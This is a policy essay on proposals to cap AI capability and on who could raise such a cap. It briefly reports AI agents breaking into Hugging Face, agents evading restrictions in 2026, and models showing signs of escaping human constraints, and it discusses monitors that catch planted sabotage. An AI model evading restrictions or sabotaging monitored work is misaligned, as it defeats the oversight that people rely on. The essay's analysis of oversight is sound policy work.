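AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *Statement*. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and leaders including Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and fuller disclosure of incidents.

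Neither a declaration that people must stay in control nor a call for pacing limits how capable an AI system may be. Neither the United States nor China led the declaration, so even a stronger text would not have bound the companies at the frontier unless those two governments agreed to it.

Aguirre welcomed the speeches but said the situation needed practical steps. He asked every country to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement and ban companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Countries without frontier developers could impose such a market ban by themselves. A company that lost access to enough large markets might change its behaviour even if its own government did nothing.

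Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it, in the same week that Xi was in Washington on a state visit. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a much more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This resembles the early stages of MIRI's path and would not require either side to accept a ceiling. But even that looks unachievable while the president describes AI as a race that America is winning.

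A week later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Those that train frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
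- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. It would not set a ceiling on AI capability, since a company could build superintelligence and still keep every promise in it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

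Outside audits could still help a later agreement by giving companies practice in opening their models to inspection. But the accord does nothing to slow the race. It does not require any company to slow down if another breaks its commitments, and no Chinese company signed it.

### China, and Britain's next step

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

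The essay is evidence that some people close to China's leadership put the risk well above zero, though it is not a negotiating position and would set no ceiling on AI capability. This matters for the race game because, if that view spread, China would have more reason to want an agreement and less reason to break one. American officials might also read the essay as an attempt to slow the United States down, since the country that is behind gains more from a halt. Inspections would be the way to test that suspicion. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. These measures would regulate AI without limiting how capable it could become.

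On 30 November Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

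Burnham now wants an international agreement and will use the G20 to seek it, which meets part of the September letter's request, but not its call for a ban. The compact as announced would set no ceiling, although "human oversight" could become a ceiling in practice if governments agreed that developers must not build what nobody can oversee. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better place than most to seek an agreement. But the group works by consensus, so the text can be no stronger than its most reluctant member allows, and in 2026 that member was almost certainly the United States.

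The same month, OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence, which shows that at least one leading company would accept more limits than its government has offered.

### What polls have asked

Voters seem more willing than their governments to restrict advanced AI, though their answers depend on the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*, a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

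The 64 per cent includes both people who chose "never", who want a permanent cap, and people who chose "until proven safe", who want a conditional ban and might accept superintelligence within a few years. The wording also makes the cautious answer easy to choose, because few people would say they want a machine nobody has shown to be safe.

In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 per cent of British adults supported a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The gap suggests that many people who want strict rules would not support a ban.

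Campaign groups paid for both polls, and neither figure comes from a question that mentioned China, slower medical progress or foreign inspectors in data centres. A government considering a treaty would want to know how many people would still support a limit if a rival might cheat, or if the limit delayed a cure for a disease in their own family. The polls do show that the public would not initially be hostile to a politician who proposed a limit. They also suggest that most voters would want to know what evidence could justify lifting it.

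## Who could raise the cap, and on what grounds?

A cap's exit rule determines who may raise it and what evidence they need first. Two treaties with the same limit could have very different effects after 20 years if one is easy to amend and the other almost impossible. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is meant to last at least 20 years, but most of the proposals set conditions for raising the cap instead of dates.

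| Proposal | What would justify a rise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | A judgement that more capable systems are safe enough | Countries, by agreement |
| Miotti | Compelling evidence that the agency can build and use such systems safely | An international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Conditions such as years of success in alignment research | The coalition, if the United States and China both agree |
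| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor models | Not specified |

Under the first four proposals, the limit stays where it is if nobody acts. Scher and colleagues' thresholds can go up or down, but either founding country could keep the cap in place indefinitely by withholding consent.

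### Consensus and consent

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and gives the two conditions for lifting it. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon. People who agree on little else could sign it partly because it leaves the details to others.

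Scientists can judge whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, and voters, who can't check the technical evidence, can decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Scientists have no special authority over that second decision. Both conditions must be met, so the ban would remain if nearly every expert thought superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it.

A treaty would need to define both conditions more precisely. Yampolskiy believes superintelligence is uncontrollable by nature, so unanimous consensus might never come. A panel could decide by a large majority instead, but someone would have to choose its members. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that would profit from a higher cap. The panel could question them without giving them a vote.

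Public support is also hard to define across borders. A majority of Americans can't consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, who would face the same danger. Support could fall after governments lifted the ban, and the statement has no procedure for reinstating it.

### A laboratory above the cap

Scientists may be unable to agree that a more capable system is safe until somebody has built one. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, could build one because it would be exempt from the ban. Its member states would not restrict narrow AI and would share the benefits of what MAGIC built.

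Unlike a company in a race, a single laboratory such as MAGIC could stop whenever it found a problem, because it would have no competitor to overtake it. It could also test safety methods on systems more capable than anyone else could lawfully build, and so produce the evidence that the other proposals require.

But the exemption recreates the danger inside MAGIC, since a model that escaped from there would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a company. The careers and budgets of MAGIC's directors would also depend on continuing its work, so if they judged their own safety evidence, they would have much the same conflict of interest as a company's executives.

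A narrower exemption might keep most of the advantage. It could limit the laboratory to systems only slightly above the cap, used only to test safeguards, and require permission from a separate body for each further step. That would still be risky, but the most capable system in the world would be only a little ahead of systems people already knew how to manage.

### OpenAI's moving limits

In an essay OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. OpenAI sees commercial and national reasons to continue, because competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and because countries increasingly want the most capable systems for themselves.

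The essay has two principles. The first is a limit set relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that safeguards must be proven sufficient before each new threshold. Faisal reports that the test for the first threshold would be monitorability, or whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing as it becomes more capable. OpenAI would measure progress by pretraining loss, alongside other evaluations.

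OpenAI argues that the limits have to be shared because a more careful company would otherwise fall behind. But the essay leaves open what the first limit would be and who would check it. Constantin notes that it also sets no penalty for a company that broke the rules. It includes no timetable and no role for governments. Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours before the essay appeared.

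In some ways this is less than OpenAI proposed in 2023, when it wanted an international authority with powers of inspection and thought people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems. OpenAI admitted then that it didn't know how to design a mechanism for that decision. In the new essay, Altman and Brockman again leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without explaining how society would do so.

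OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has gone further than the essay. In Mowshowitz's summary (*An Alien Mind*, 2026), Pachocki's position in September was that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination. In December, he told MIT Technology Review that "We must establish a stopping point," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

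Linking the limit to human ability makes some sense, because the danger depends partly on how far AI is ahead of the people supervising it. But people become more capable when they use AI, so a careless definition could let the limit rise with each new model. Suppose an unaided expert scores 100 on some scale and AI is allowed to score 20 points higher than people, which sets the limit at 120. If experts using an AI at that level score 130, the limit rises to 150, and if experts using the next model score 160, it rises to 180. Each round would add 30 points with no new evidence of safety. A workable rule would have to compare AI with people who aren't using it.

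The limit should also be able to fall. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman mentions only increases. But AISI has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the limit on AI capability depends on how well people can monitor models, it should fall when that ability declines.

### Is a moving limit a limit?

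A limit can rise and still be a real limit. A bank may lend more as its capital grows, but the rule still restricts its lending because a regulator checks the capital. OpenAI's limits have no such regulator, so for now any developer could raise them by declaring its safeguards sufficient. Downes is therefore right that the proposal as it stands amounts to no limits, but an independent judge with the power to refuse would answer most of his objection.

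Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies responsible for it, and suggests that Altman could do something about it himself. The essay's reply is that restraint by one company mostly helps its rivals, and OpenAI did pause its own training in September. That is a fair defence of asking for shared rules, but it makes the lack of enforcement harder to excuse, because a company worried about being undercut should want its rivals inspected.

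Other critics object to the method of measurement. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's two essays would leave companies to score themselves, while Kaplan's reply for Anthropic includes outside evaluators working inside companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, supports making developers demonstrate control before they train further, but argues that a text-prediction score can't show what an agent will do with access to other software.

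A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing, but considers it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, calls loss a good candidate for one of several measures. As pretraining methods improve, developers could train increasingly capable models within a fixed FLOP limit, whereas under a limit on loss they would only reach the limit sooner.

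Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, also calls the essay as a whole excellent for opposing "handover", the idea that people should eventually let AI systems take charge. But he objects that opposing handover isn't a plan for avoiding it. He argues that once a superintelligence existed, there would be strong pressure to let it decide more and more, and that every alternative he knows of looks worse or would soon collapse. He concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

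The computer scientist Boaz Barak has offered something closer to a plan, which is to use AI to monitor other AI and to keep trustworthy systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Barak himself says people will quickly lose control on the present path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, adds that even the better path requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. So OpenAI's essay gives a sensible reason for a limit, but neither the essay nor its sympathisers explain how to turn that reason into a rule.

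### What would count as evidence

The evidence for raising a cap has to come mostly from systems below it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before a developer continued any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and acknowledges that it will be hard to make one for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

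Test results would be more convincing if the developer had predicted them. Before training each model, it could publish a forecast of how often the model would break its instructions and how many violations the monitors would catch. Outside testers would check the forecast. If the forecasts held for several models in a row, whoever decides whether to raise the cap would have some reason to trust a forecast for a model slightly above it. If they kept failing, the developer would have no case for exceeding the cap.

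The tests should also resemble real work. O'Shei wants testers to use isolated environments to check what a model can do, whether it stays within its permissions and how it behaves when something goes wrong. The 2026 break-ins happened when agents with real tools found ways around restrictions, and such tests could at least look for the same failures. Some tests would need to give the model no sign that it was being tested.

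The public or its representatives should decide whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk, since none of this evidence settles that question. They can decide sensibly only if someone other than the developer has already checked the technical case.

### One request under two schemes

Suppose the leading companies have agreed not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.70, and one of them asks to train a model to 0.66. The agreed milestone is that monitors catch at least 99 per cent of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. The company's monitors miss three attempts in 600 trials, a rate of 0.5 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 1.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

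Under OpenAI's scheme, the company might have nobody to present this to except its rivals. Rivals already at the limit would want it raised and those far behind would want it kept, so their answers might have little to do with the monitors. If they accepted the measured rate, the company could go ahead. OpenAI's second principle suggests that each rival would then have to demonstrate its own safeguards. If the new limit applied to everyone automatically, a company whose monitors missed one attempt in ten could use it too. If the rivals refused, the applicant could train the model anyway without penalty.

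Scher and colleagues' agreement limits the FLOP used in training. Suppose the model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the legal maximum. On-site inspectors could not approve it, so the company's government would have to ask the coalition to raise the limit. Technical staff could repeat the tests and demand 600 more. If the monitors missed three of those as well, the total would be six misses in 1,200 tests, and the upper estimate of the miss rate would fall just below 1 per cent.

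Passing that test would not be enough, because Scher and colleagues want years of success in alignment as well as good monitors. Even if the staff were satisfied, China or the United States could refuse because the applicant came from the other country. A general rise to 10²⁶ FLOP would also raise the limit for every other developer, so the coalition would do better to approve only this run, under inspection, much as the *Tentative Draft* allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

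The same evidence would probably be enough to raise the cap under OpenAI's scheme, where nobody has the power to refuse, but not under Scher and colleagues' scheme, where either founder can refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A cap that neither creeps up nor sticks

Companies can apply repeatedly, and a single mistaken approval could cause a disaster. Suppose a judging body approves 80 per cent of safe requests and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and companies make one request a year. The table shows what happens if several such bodies judge independently and all must approve.

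| Approvals needed | Chance that an unsafe request passes within ten years | Average number of tries for a safe request |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 1.3 |
| Two | 34% | 1.6 |
| Three | 8% | 2 |

Requiring three approvals to raise the cap greatly reduces the danger and delays a safe increase by less than a year on average. A scientific panel could judge the technical evidence, the member states could judge whether they could enforce the new limit, and legislatures or a public vote could decide whether to accept the risk. Companies would supply evidence but have no vote.

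The benefit disappears if the same pressure influences all three. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations end up speeding the arrival of advanced AI, whatever their original goal. In the same post, the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them but feel they can't stop by themselves. Governments that depended on AI companies for taxes or weapons could face the same pressure. A developer should therefore need permission before it buys the chips for a larger run, when a refusal would waste little money.

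The opposite failure is keeping the cap after the reasons for it have gone. To reduce this risk, the bodies could publish their tests in advance, answer each request by a deadline and explain what further evidence would change a refusal. They would also have to permit the safety research that could produce that evidence. A founding country that preferred a permanent halt could still block an increase, but it would have to do so publicly, after the technical case for raising the cap had succeeded.

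Each rise should also be provisional. The new limit could expire after two years unless all three bodies renewed it. For the expiry to be enforceable, the first models above the old limit would have to stay on guarded servers until the renewal, since nobody can recall published weights.
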